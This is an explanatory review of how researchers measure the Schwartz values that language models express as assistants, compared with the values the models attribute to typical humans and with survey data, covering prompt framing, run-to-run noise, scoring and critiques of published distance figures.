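# How the values a language model expresses as an assistant differ from the values it attributes to typical humans

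## What is being compared, and why might one model have two value profiles?

Researchers have begun giving large language models the questionnaires psychologists use to measure what people consider important in life. A chat model normally answers as an AI assistant, but it will answer as a typical person if prompted to, and the same values can rank differently in the two sets of answers. Surveys of real people provide a third set, which may match either of the other two or neither.

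In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a statement from one such questionnaire, "I seek out pleasure in life", under two prompts. One prompt gave the statement and a five-point scale without specifying who the respondent was. The other told the model to answer as a prototypical human and not as an AI. The variance between models, a measure of how widely their ratings spread, was 15.8 times as high with no role as under the human role. A change that large almost certainly means that some models rated the statement differently under the two prompts, although the ratio does not show which rating was higher.

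The ratings might differ because the assistant has different priorities from the person it imagines. The assistant may also rate the statement low only because its developers trained it not to claim pleasures, in which case the rating would be weak evidence of its priorities. Plisiecki and colleagues found some support for this second explanation, since the items with the largest ratios included several on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. But those items also included some on persistence and dressing well, and the human role made the models' answers more alike across the questionnaires in general, with a typical variance about 61% lower. The difference could also come from social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. We cannot separate these explanations with only two ratings of one item.

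The word "value", applied to a model, therefore means a pattern in its answers or behaviour. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), uses psychological terms in general this way and does not claim that models have subjective experience. If a model agrees that it seeks out pleasure, its rating is not evidence that it feels any. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a stronger definition, in which a model's values are a latent and stable preference structure that its judgments reflect across many contexts. This definition also leaves out experience, but it requires stability, which a single questionnaire cannot establish.

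### Base models, post-training and the assistant

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of books, articles and websites. Ye and colleagues write the result as

P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t ; θ)

where x_t is the next token, x_<t is all the text before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula makes it easier to see how one model can have two value profiles. When a researcher gives the same questionnaire twice, θ stays the same. Only x_<t changes, by a few lines about who is answering, and those lines can be enough to make a "5" more probable than a "2". The two answers need not contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

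A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives in the voice the text suggests, so the opening of a sermon leads to more sermon. Post-training then turns the base model into one that follows instructions and answers questions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as teaching the model to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The methods include training on example conversations that people have selected, training against a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

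The default assistant persona is the character a chat model presents when nobody has assigned it another role. The literature uses the term "persona" loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives one of the clearer definitions: the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona if their values stay consistent. The definition fits human authors better than it fits the assistant, which had written nothing before post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises one hypothesis, the persona selection model, which holds that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned to simulate in pre-training.

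A model's default persona is itself a character. Lu and colleagues had three models play up to 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and compared the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) in those roles with the activations behind ordinary assistant answers. The assistant was close to roles such as generalist, interpreter and synthesizer, and far from the fool, the zealot or the pirate, depending on the model. A questionnaire prompt that doesn't specify who is answering will therefore usually get this character's answers.

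### The Schwartz values

Most work comparing the values of models and people uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. According to the theory, values are broad goals that guide a person's judgments and behaviour, and people everywhere recognise the same values but rank them differently. The original version has ten values in four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | Values | Opposite group |
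|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people one is close to); universalism (justice, tolerance, protection of nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Conservation | Security (personal safety, a stable society); conformity (keeping rules, not upsetting others); tradition (family, cultural or religious practice) | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (ambition and success); power (control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
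| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (excitement and new experience) | Conservation |

The tenth value, hedonism (enjoying life's pleasures), lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues split the ten values into 19, for instance dividing benevolence into caring and dependability, and universalism into concern, tolerance and nature.

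The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. For example, a person who wants independence will often want variety too, and will tend to care less about following rules. Researchers test this by correlating people's scores on every pair of values and then placing the values on a flat map, with highly correlated values close together. In human samples, the map is roughly circular, with the values in the order the theory predicts. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in an early version of *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, note that psychologists have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) divides the circle in half, treating openness to change and self-enhancement together as a "personal focus".

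The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes imaginary people. Respondents rate how similar each one is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One item, which measures the caring part of benevolence, reads, "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to." The revised questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, and the 19 resulting scores form the respondent's value profile. Researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's own average rating from each, so that the profile shows priorities rather than a habit of rating everything high.

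### Three profiles and the differences between them

When the respondent is a language model, there are three profiles to distinguish. The assistant profile, A, is the one a model gives when it answers as itself or with no role assigned. The estimated human norm, E, is the one the same model gives when prompted to answer as a typical human or to predict how one would answer. The measured human norm, H, is the average profile of real people in a named survey sample.

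*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) draws a related distinction between a model's intrinsic values and its prompted ones. Its prompts tell the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value, for example by giving that value the top score on a six-point scale. E is also a prompted profile, but its prompt names a typical person and leaves the model to fill in the values. The distinction between A and E can be unclear. A prompt in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asks the model to respond "as if you were an individual reflecting on your current internal state", which one model might interpret as a question about itself and another as a request to play a person.

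Three differences follow, and they can be computed for each value separately. The perceived gap, A − E, is the distance between the assistant and the model's own picture of people. The estimation error, E − H, is the distance between that picture and the survey. The actual gap, A − H, is the distance between the assistant and the people surveyed. They are connected by simple arithmetic:

A − H = (A − E) + (E − H)

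Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's centred score for benevolence is 1.0, the model's estimate for a typical human is 0.3, and the average among people surveyed is 0.8. The perceived gap between the assistant and a typical human is 0.7, but the actual gap is only 0.2 because the model's estimate for people is 0.5 too low. If the assistant's score and the model's estimate are instead both 1.0 and the survey average is 0.3, the perceived gap is zero but the actual gap is 0.7, all of it hidden by the error in the estimate. The perceived gap alone therefore does not show how far an assistant is from real people. Calculating these gaps also requires all three profiles to come from the same items and scoring, so the profiles cannot be taken from studies that use different questionnaires.

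### Knowing what people value without sharing it

A novelist who despises revenge can write a convincing avenger, but she has to know what such a person would want, notice and say. Pre-training may give a model a similar skill. The text it learns from comes from people with very different priorities, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* points out that inferring a speaker's persona can make their text easier to predict. Post-training then changes how the model writes as the assistant, but there is no obvious reason for it to erase what the model has learned about everyone else. An assistant that had lost this knowledge would be bad at helping people draft a speech or understand a relative.

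*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025, the later published version) reports an early case of the split. In its human data, the caring part of benevolence ranks first of the 19 values. When the prompt assigned no role, OpenAI's GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023, ranked caring 18th and obedience to rules first. When the prompts told it to answer as people with names such as Ms. Garcia or Mr. Duffy, caring tied for first with four other values. The model could evidently produce the human priority, though its answers without a role did not show this.

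This is an extreme case, because GPT-4-0314 was the only one of the six models in the study whose ranking with no role had almost no relation to the human one. It also gave inconsistent ratings to items that measure the same value, and Rozen and colleagues suspect that such answers reflect artefacts of the training data more than any coherent set of values. In addition, answering as a named person is not quite the same as answering as a typical human.

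The comparison with a novelist also suggests two ways in which E could be wrong. Some novelists' characters all sound like the author. If the assistant's priorities similarly influence how the model describes other people, E will move towards A and the perceived gap will be too small. Other novelists write stock characters. A model that does this may exaggerate how selfish or how conventional people are, and the perceived gap may then be too large. The analogy is limited because a novelist has convictions of her own apart from her characters, and it is disputed whether a language model has anything equivalent.

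### Who is the typical human?

The instruction to answer as a typical human is ambiguous. In their human-simulation prompt, Plisiecki and colleagues ask for a "prototypical" human, a "representative, average" one and a "typical" one within a few lines, and these words can describe different people. They also acknowledge that asking for a prototype may encourage normative answers, in which the model describes how a person ought to be.

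A "typical human" could mean the average of humanity, but no survey covers humanity evenly, so any global mean depends on who took part. Rozen and colleagues took their human ranking from a non-representative sample of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, with a mean age of 34 and 59% women. They compared it with representative samples in the European Social Survey and found a correlation of 0.79, which supports the broad order of values in Europe but is weaker evidence for the rest of the world.

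A national average is easier to define. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a nationally representative sample of 959 people in the United States, all of whom completed the 57-item questionnaire, and their mean scores can serve as an American norm. A prompt in English that mentions no country doesn't specify which norm to use, so it might or might not lead a model to something like the American one.

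"Typical" can also mean the most common kind of person. Zhang and colleagues used scores on the ten Schwartz values to group about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, into five types. The largest type, high on stimulation and self-direction, made up 37.1% of respondents, so even the most common type excludes more than 60% of them. The next largest, at 24.4%, scored low on all ten values. Countries also differ in their mix of types. A mean can describe people even less well. If half of a population ranks tradition near the top and the other half ranks it near the bottom, its average rank is in the middle, where almost nobody placed it.

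Under the last reading, which nobody would choose deliberately, typical humans are the people who wrote most of the text the model learned from. They are not a random sample of humanity, since many people write little or nothing online. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites earlier audits that found commercial models aligned with WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Those audits do not establish which population a model's estimate of a typical human reflects, but a similar tilt in E would not be surprising. Such an estimate could be close to the American average and still far from the global one, so the size of the estimation error depends on which sample supplies H.

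## How are the two profiles elicited and compared?

To compare one model's profiles, a researcher asks it the same questions under different descriptions of who is answering, repeats each version many times, and scores all the answers the same way. H comes from people's answers to the same questions. The choices made at each step can change a profile, sometimes in ways that have little to do with values.

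### Choosing the questions

Tens of thousands of people have completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, so A, E and H can all be measured with the same items. But assistants rarely rate portraits of imaginary people in normal use. The prompts in *Value Portrait* (2025) are closer to everyday conversation. The model reads a message, such as a chatbot user's question or a letter to an advice column, and a possible reply, then rates how similar the reply is to its "own thoughts". Other instruments have the model choose between two replies, or have it write freely and then use a second model to identify the values in the text.

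In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods give the same profile. They gave 35 versions of open-weight models 5,144 situations from four collections, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over AI policy. The models rated replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies, and wrote their own answers without being given options. Separately, they completed a 40-item version of the questionnaire. The table ranks the ten Schwartz values by their average score under each method, with 1 as the highest.

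| Value | Questionnaire | Rating one reply | Choosing between two | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

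Conformity ranks first when models rate replies but ninth on the questionnaire, while universalism ranks second on the questionnaire but ninth in free text. Within individual models, the rankings from ratings and from choices had a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.50 between choices and free text, 0.44 between ratings and free text, and only 0.04 between the questionnaire and free text. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network. It then preferred a different reply in every head-to-head choice and, in its own written answer, recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan.

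Some of this disagreement comes from the measurement. The questionnaire's portraits do not correspond to the situations, and the columns average different sets of models, from 14 for the questionnaire to 34 for free text. The free-text ranking also depends on the model that scored the answers, which found no values in almost half of them. Chetvergov and colleagues had set a minimum amount of scorable material for concluding whether the profiles match, and no model met it in all four collections, so they leave open whether a model has one underlying profile.

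None of the study's prompts assigned a human role, so it concerns only A. It still matters for the perceived gap, because if A came from free text and E from a questionnaire, much of A − E could be a difference between methods. A single questionnaire prompt also supports claims only about questionnaire answers, and doesn't show whether those answers predict what a model does.

A more basic objection to the Schwartz values is that psychologists developed and tested them on people. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an alternative from text written by models. They scored 33 models under 21 prompts each, looked for groups of values that rose and fell together, and found five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that this system predicts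 models' safety scores better than the Schwartz values do. But their prompts steered each model towards particular values, so the five factors describe a range of prompted characters as well as the default assistant. Researchers would also have to collect human scores on the same factors before computing E − H or A − H. The Schwartz questionnaire is still the practical choice for comparing models with people, even if it misses something specific to models.

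### Setting the respondent's identity

The instructions that come before the questions determine which profile the answers belong to. Researchers use five main framings.

| Framing | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No role | How much is this person like you? | A, from the character the model presents by default |
| Answer as yourself | How well does this reflect your own values? | A, including anything the model has learned to say about itself |
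| Play a typical human | You are an average human being. | E, as the answers of one imagined person |
| Predict a typical human | How would a typical person answer? | E, as a judgement about someone else |
| Name a population | How would people in Brazil have answered in 2020? | E for a group that a survey may have covered |

The basic prompt used by Rozen and colleagues belongs to the first row. It repeats the questionnaire's instructions, asks for ratings without explanations, and adds nothing about the respondent. *Knowing But Not Doing* uses a more explicit prompt that asks about the values "typically associated with your responses and behavior in general". A model could answer by describing how it usually behaves, without making any claim about an inner life. Explicit questions about the self might also trigger learned disclaimers more often, so results from the first two framings are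 worth reporting separately.

For the third row, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) uses sentences such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Plisiecki and colleagues' human-simulation prompt uses the same framing at greater length.

Prediction prompts often include role-play, which the table doesn't show. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model predict how a described person would answer in a stated country and year, but the second half of the same prompt begins, "You are a survey respondent". Mixing the two may matter because *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person role-play produced more varied answers than other formats.

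*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) distinguishes a generic prompt, which asks for a typical human, from a country prompt, which asks for a typical individual of a named country. Only the country prompt tells the model which survey its answers will be compared with. With the generic prompt, the researcher chooses H afterwards. In either case, the sample has to represent the population. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* selects 152 of its 959 American participants so that their priorities differ from one another as much as possible. This is sensible for testing a model on unusual users, but the average of those 152 would poorly represent Americans as a whole.

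### Playing a person or forecasting a population

A model prompted to play a typical person gives one set of answers, whereas a forecast describes how answers vary across many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a population rate a tradition item 5 out of 6 and the other 40% rate it 2, so the mean is 3.8. Even a model that can predict these percentages exactly will answer 5 on every run if it plays the most common kind of person. Compared with the survey mean, it will seem to be wrong by 1.2 points.

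One way around this is to simulate many different people. In a pilot for *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each simulated person picks one option, and the share choosing option x is

S(x) = (1/N) Σ_j 1{x̂_j = x}

where N is the number of simulated people, x̂_j is the option that person j picks, and the term in braces counts 1 if that option is x and 0 otherwise. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation* builds its simulated people from real respondents to the World Values Survey. To simulate Moldova, for instance, it samples Moldovan respondents, turns their answers into descriptions, reads off the probability the model gives each option under each description, and averages. A much cheaper method is to ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

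These methods can give different estimates from the same model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls it a "knowledge-to-simulation gap" when a model can state a distribution of answers accurately but does not reproduce it when generating answers one by one. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern on nine tasks, where most general-purpose models were closer to the human data when they stated the distribution than when researchers sampled them repeatedly. It measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Models specialised for behavioural science tended to show the reverse, and one, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

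For an ordinary chat model, a stated forecast is probably the better test of what it has learned about people. Role-play shows which person it produces when prompted to be typical. Either can serve as E, but the perceived gap may differ depending on which is used. Role-play has the advantage of using the same items and response format as A, so fewer things change between the two profiles.

### Repeating the questions

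A model's answers vary from run to run because it selects each token partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature. At 0 the model almost always gives the same answer, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes 0.7 as the usual compromise between reproducible and varied answers. Rozen and colleagues gave each model each prompt 300 times at both settings, which showed that Google's Gemini Pro was more sensitive to temperature than GPT-4. When GPT-4 answered as people with various names, its centred score for the caring part of benevolence was 0.66 at one temperature and 0.65 at the other. Gemini Pro's score fell from 1.56 at temperature 0 to −0.10 at 0.7, which moved caring from third place to thirteenth out of 19.

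Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't show what a slightly different prompt would have produced. Nguyen and Ahmad measured the two kinds of variation separately. They put ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, to 12 models. Nine descriptions of the respondent paired "average", "typical" or neither word with "human being", "person" or "individual", and a tenth was "world citizen". Each came in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, for 30 prompts in all. They also ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds. For model m and question q, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

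NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs and reached 5.56 in the worst case. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a two-dimensional map of national values, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its original answer under only 4 of the 29 alternative prompts.

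The ratio is a deliberately strict test, because adding the two standard deviations gives an upper limit on the combined noise. GPT-4o's answers about happiness have a ratio of 1.19. If the two sources of noise are independent, their standard deviations should instead be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers the ratio to 0.84. However, the study understates random variation for Claude, whose σ_seed is zero only because its interface offered no way to vary the seed.

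The 49 failures also do not apply directly to the perceived gap. Every prompt assigned a human identity, so the study tested only E, and its ratio compares models with each other, whereas A − E compares one model with itself. The need to vary the wording still applies, to both the assistant and the human prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score for a value ranges from 1.0 to 1.4 across several assistant prompts and from 0.1 to 0.7 across several human ones. The perceived gap could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3, depending on the pair of prompts. A study with one prompt per profile would report a single number from that range without showing how wide the range was.

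The survey items should keep their original wording. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad rephrased a question about the importance of God to avoid a refusal, and its median ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original wording. Rewording items would also weaken the comparison with H, because people answered the original versions.

Refusals need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded both questions for that model because coding the refusals as zero variation would have made it look perfectly consistent. If an assistant refuses a question as itself but answers it as a human, that item has no assistant answer to compare with the human one. Dropping such items could understate the gap between the two profiles if they differ most on contested subjects.

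The order of the options also affects the answers. In a test with the small model Phi-3-mini, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of the samples and then converted those answers back. The average answer differed between the two orders by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a full point on the questionnaire's six-point scale. STONIC detected an order effect in all 18 models with enough data to test, with ten leaning towards option A and eight leaning away from it. Because the direction varies, no single correction will work for every model. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that changing the order across runs is the only workable remedy when a researcher can see only a hosted model's text. Researchers can also vary the reply format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares prompts for an option's number with prompts for its full text.

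### Scoring and comparing the profiles

*AI and My Values* (2026) gives the standard scoring rule for the 57-item questionnaire:

centred score = mean rating of the value's three items − mean rating of all 57 items

Centring corrects for a tendency to rate everything high. It also removes an order effect that raises every rating by the same amount, but not one that affects some items more than others.

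Because each value has three items, the 19 centred scores add up to zero, so changing the ratings for one value shifts the centred scores of all the others. If training leads an assistant to rate the hedonism items 1 when it would otherwise have rated them 4, its overall mean falls by 3/19, or about 0.16, and its centred score for every other value rises by that amount. Part of an apparently strong priority for benevolence could therefore be a side effect of low hedonism ratings.

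The following example uses invented centred scores for the four higher-order groups. The last column gives the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the perceived gap,

d(A, E) = √ Σ_i (A_i − E_i)²

| | Self-transcendence | Openness | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 | |
| E | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | |
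| H | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | |
| A − E (perceived gap) | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.24 |
| E − H (estimation error) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| A − H (actual gap) | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.01 |

The signed differences add up in every column, as in 0.6 = 0.8 + (−0.2) for self-transcendence. Adding the distances gives 1.24 + 0.28 = 1.52, but the actual distance is 1.01. Distances have no sign, so they don't show that the two differences point in opposite directions. This model underestimates how much people care about self-transcendence and overestimates how much they care about self-enhancement, and both errors make its assistant look further from people than it is. Readers need the signed differences for each value to see this. Distances also tend to grow with the number of values, so a distance based on four groups of values is not comparable with one based on 19 values.

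A and E correlate at about 0.90 in this example, even though the distance between them is larger than the actual gap. Correlation measures whether two profiles rise and fall together, not how far they spread, and A is nearly three times as spread out as E. If A were exactly three times E on every value, the correlation would be 1. Rank correlation doesn't measure spread either. It is 0.80 here because the only difference in order is that the assistant puts openness above conservation and the imagined human does the reverse.

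In Rozen and colleagues' data, GPT-4 answered as named people at temperature 0 and ranked the two power values 18th and 19th, exactly where people rank them. But its centred scores for those values were −2.60 and −2.82, compared with human averages of −1.33 and −1.40, so GPT-4's imagined people reject power about twice as strongly as real people do.

### Do the answers fit together as a person's would?

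An average profile can look human even when the individual questionnaires behind it do not. Rozen and colleagues tested whether models' answers keep the circular pattern of compatible and conflicting values found in human samples. They used the basic prompt and four others. Three of these had the model answer as a person with a given name, as someone with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character from a short biography the model had written. The fourth, which they call a value anchor, had it answer as a person who prioritises one value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution".

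For each prompt, they mapped the 19 values from their correlations across the 300 runs, rotated and shifted the map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between each value's two positions. This sum, the misfit, is zero for a perfect match. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt, depending on the model and temperature, from 0.10 to 0.23 with the value anchor, and from 0.12 to 0.75 with the other three prompts.

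Rozen and colleagues conclude from the basic prompt that a language model is not an individual with a coherent set of priorities. The inconsistent answers they found to items on the same value support this, but the maps are weaker evidence. A human map shows how different people vary, whereas 300 runs of the basic prompt are more like one person filling in the same form 300 times. If that person's priorities were perfectly stable, the answers would vary only through noise, and we would have no reason to expect noise to form a circle. A stable A could therefore still produce a poor map.

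The value anchor works so well because it supplies the missing variation. When a prompt named one value, most of the models also raised the neighbouring values on the Schwartz circle and lowered the opposite ones, although the prompt mentioned none of them. The models have evidently learned which values go together in people. But this doesn't show that they have learned what a typical human's values are. A set of runs that uses each anchor in turn contains as many simulated people devoted to power as to caring, which no real population does.

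Small changes in procedure affected the maps as well. With named people at temperature 0.7, the misfit for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.44 when it received all 57 items in one prompt and 0.69 when it received them one at a time. The same change lowered the misfit for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 0.57 to 0.37. The average rankings were steadier, and many combinations of model and prompt correlated above 0.8 with the human order. A single prompt, run many times, can therefore give a usable estimate of which values a profile ranks high or low, provided other wordings agree. It is much less useful for estimating the size of a gap, and almost useless for estimating how values vary across the people the model imagines.

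## How far are the assistant's values from those of surveyed people?

Researchers who compare assistants with surveyed people generally find a gap between their values, but its size varies widely between models and its direction depends partly on how values are measured. In the largest such study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 people interviewed between 2017 and 2022 for the most recent wave of the World Values Survey.

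### How large is the distance?

Zhang and colleagues asked every model 242 questions from the survey, on religion, politics, economics and social life. They asked each question in 625 situations, which combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each, for a total of roughly 150,000 queries per model.

The questions do not come from a Schwartz questionnaire, so five language models labelled each one with the Schwartz values it involves, and Zhang and colleagues kept the labels that a majority chose. They converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1. A respondent's score for value k is then an average:

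v_k = (1/|Q_k|) Σ s_q, summed over the questions q in Q_k

where Q_k is the set of questions labelled with that value and s_q is the converted answer to question q. Ten averages turn each person into a point with ten coordinates. A country is a cloud of such points, one for each respondent, and a model is a cloud with one point for each situation.

To compare two clouds, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the Wasserstein distance that treats both as bell-shaped:

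W₂² = ‖μ_m − μ_h‖² + D

Here μ_m and μ_h are the average profiles of the model and the human group, and D measures how much the two sets of profiles differ in spread. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. The difference between the averages accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance. For example, a model at a distance of 0.80 would have a squared distance of 0.64, with 0.59 coming from the difference between the averages and 0.05 from the difference in spread.

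The models' answers also varied less than people's. Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of 21 representative models had a smaller variance than any country. This is not very surprising, because a country's variance comes from thousands of different people, while a model's comes from one model answering in different situations.

Zhang and colleagues also list each model's ordinary Euclidean distance from the global human mean, its three highest-scoring values, and the nearest of their five types of survey respondent. The table shows a selection of these results.

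| Model | Distance from human mean | Highest-scoring values | Nearest human type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | Hedonism, power, benevolence | Conventional Authority |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction | Conventional Authority |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity | Conventional Authority |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity | Dynamic Challenger |
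| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | Dynamic Challenger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence | Conventional Authority |

Dividing a model's distance from the surveyed people by √10 gives its typical difference on each of the ten values. On a scale from 0 to 1, that difference is about 0.17 for Doubao, 0.19 for Opus and 0.48 for Gemini. If people averaged exactly 0.5 on every value, the largest possible typical difference would be 0.5 (a total distance of 1.58), so Gemini's scores are probably close to one end of the scale on most values. A result that extreme needs checking with another questionnaire before anyone treats it as a measure of Gemini's priorities.

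These distances are difficult to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not describe centring each respondent's scores. Without centring, a respondent who agrees with everything will be far from the mean whatever their priorities. The second-largest human type, which scores low on all ten values, may also consist partly of people who avoid strong answers.

The prompts also described a situation the respondent was in, so the profiles don't reflect only the default assistant persona. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the situation, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Differences in stimulation are therefore harder to attribute to the default character than differences in benevolence. Having the models reason before answering had a smaller effect. Averaged across models, the largest change was 0.056, for hedonism.

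### What is a normal distance between people?

Zhang and colleagues express each model's distance as a percentage above or below 0.527, which they call the average human-to-human distance. Doubao is 1.8% above that average, Opus 15.3% and Gemini 185.8%. These percentages make sense only if 0.527 is the same kind of distance as the models' figures.

If it is the average distance between two randomly chosen people, it is not. Each model's figure is a distance from the mean, and two people usually differ from each other by more than either differs from the average. For two people x and y drawn independently from a population with mean μ,

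E‖x − y‖² = 2 E‖x − μ‖²

where E stands for the average over all such draws. A typical distance between two people is thus about √2 times a typical distance from the mean. Dividing 0.527 by √2 gives a comparable baseline of roughly 0.37, against which Doubao would be 44% further out than a typical person and Opus 63%. On this reading, the published percentages understate the gap.

However, the other published figures fit this reading poorly. The five human types lie between 0.171 and 0.691 from the global mean, and their squared distances, weighted by population share, average 0.150. If everyone within a type gave identical answers, the root-mean-square distance between two people would be √(2 × 0.150), or about 0.55, which is above 0.527. Differences within types would increase it. A plain average can be somewhat lower than a root-mean-square one, so this reading is doubtful but not ruled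 out. The 0.527 figure cannot be an average distance between countries, because the largest such distance is 0.484.

The most likely explanation may be that the label is wrong and 0.527 is the average person's distance from the mean. The percentages would then compare quantities of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues' description neither confirms this nor rules it out, so the raw distances are safer to use than the percentages.

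Either way, some models are no further from the average than many people are. The smallest human type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents, is centred 0.691 from the mean. Six of the 22 models listed individually are closer than that, including Doubao and both Claude models. If Zhang and colleagues base their claim that models lie outside the range of human diversity on distance alone, it is too strong for these six. The six might still combine values in a way that no person does, since distance doesn't show direction.

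The comparison with countries has a similar weakness, because a model can be unlike every national average and still resemble many individuals. Averaging over a population cancels out most individual differences, so national averages lie close together. An ordinary person may be further from their own country's average than that average is from any other country's.

### Do the models share an idealised set of values?

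Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a "highly concentrated, idealized value core", but their results support this only in part. Nine of the 12 closed-source models they list are closest to the Dynamic Challenger, a human type with high scores for stimulation (0.85), power (0.69) and self-direction (0.65). Six of those nine are OpenAI models, so much of the convergence is among one company's products. Only one of the ten open-weight models is closest to that type.

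This type is also a strange ideal, because the main text places it at a "socially endorsed extreme" while the appendix describes it as a minority defined by extreme power orientation. The models that match it do not appear to share that orientation, since none of them has power among its three highest values. Matching only means that they are closer to this type than to the other four, so they may still be far from it.

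The highest-scoring value differs between models as well. It is stimulation for 11 of the 22, achievement for five, self-direction for three, universalism for two and hedonism for one. Benevolence comes first for none of them, though many people would expect it at the top of an idealised profile. Answers from the two Claude models, which are among the newest, are much more widely spread than those from the other closed-source models, so "highly concentrated" does not describe them well.

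A more basic problem is that the labels may not measure the values they name. One survey question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five labelling models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, though Schwartz's theory puts care for people one is close to under benevolence. A model that calls friends very important therefore receives a higher stimulation score. The human results also look odd, because the average respondent's three highest values are universalism, power and conformity, whereas the two power values ranked lowest of 19 in the questionnaire data that Rozen and colleagues used.

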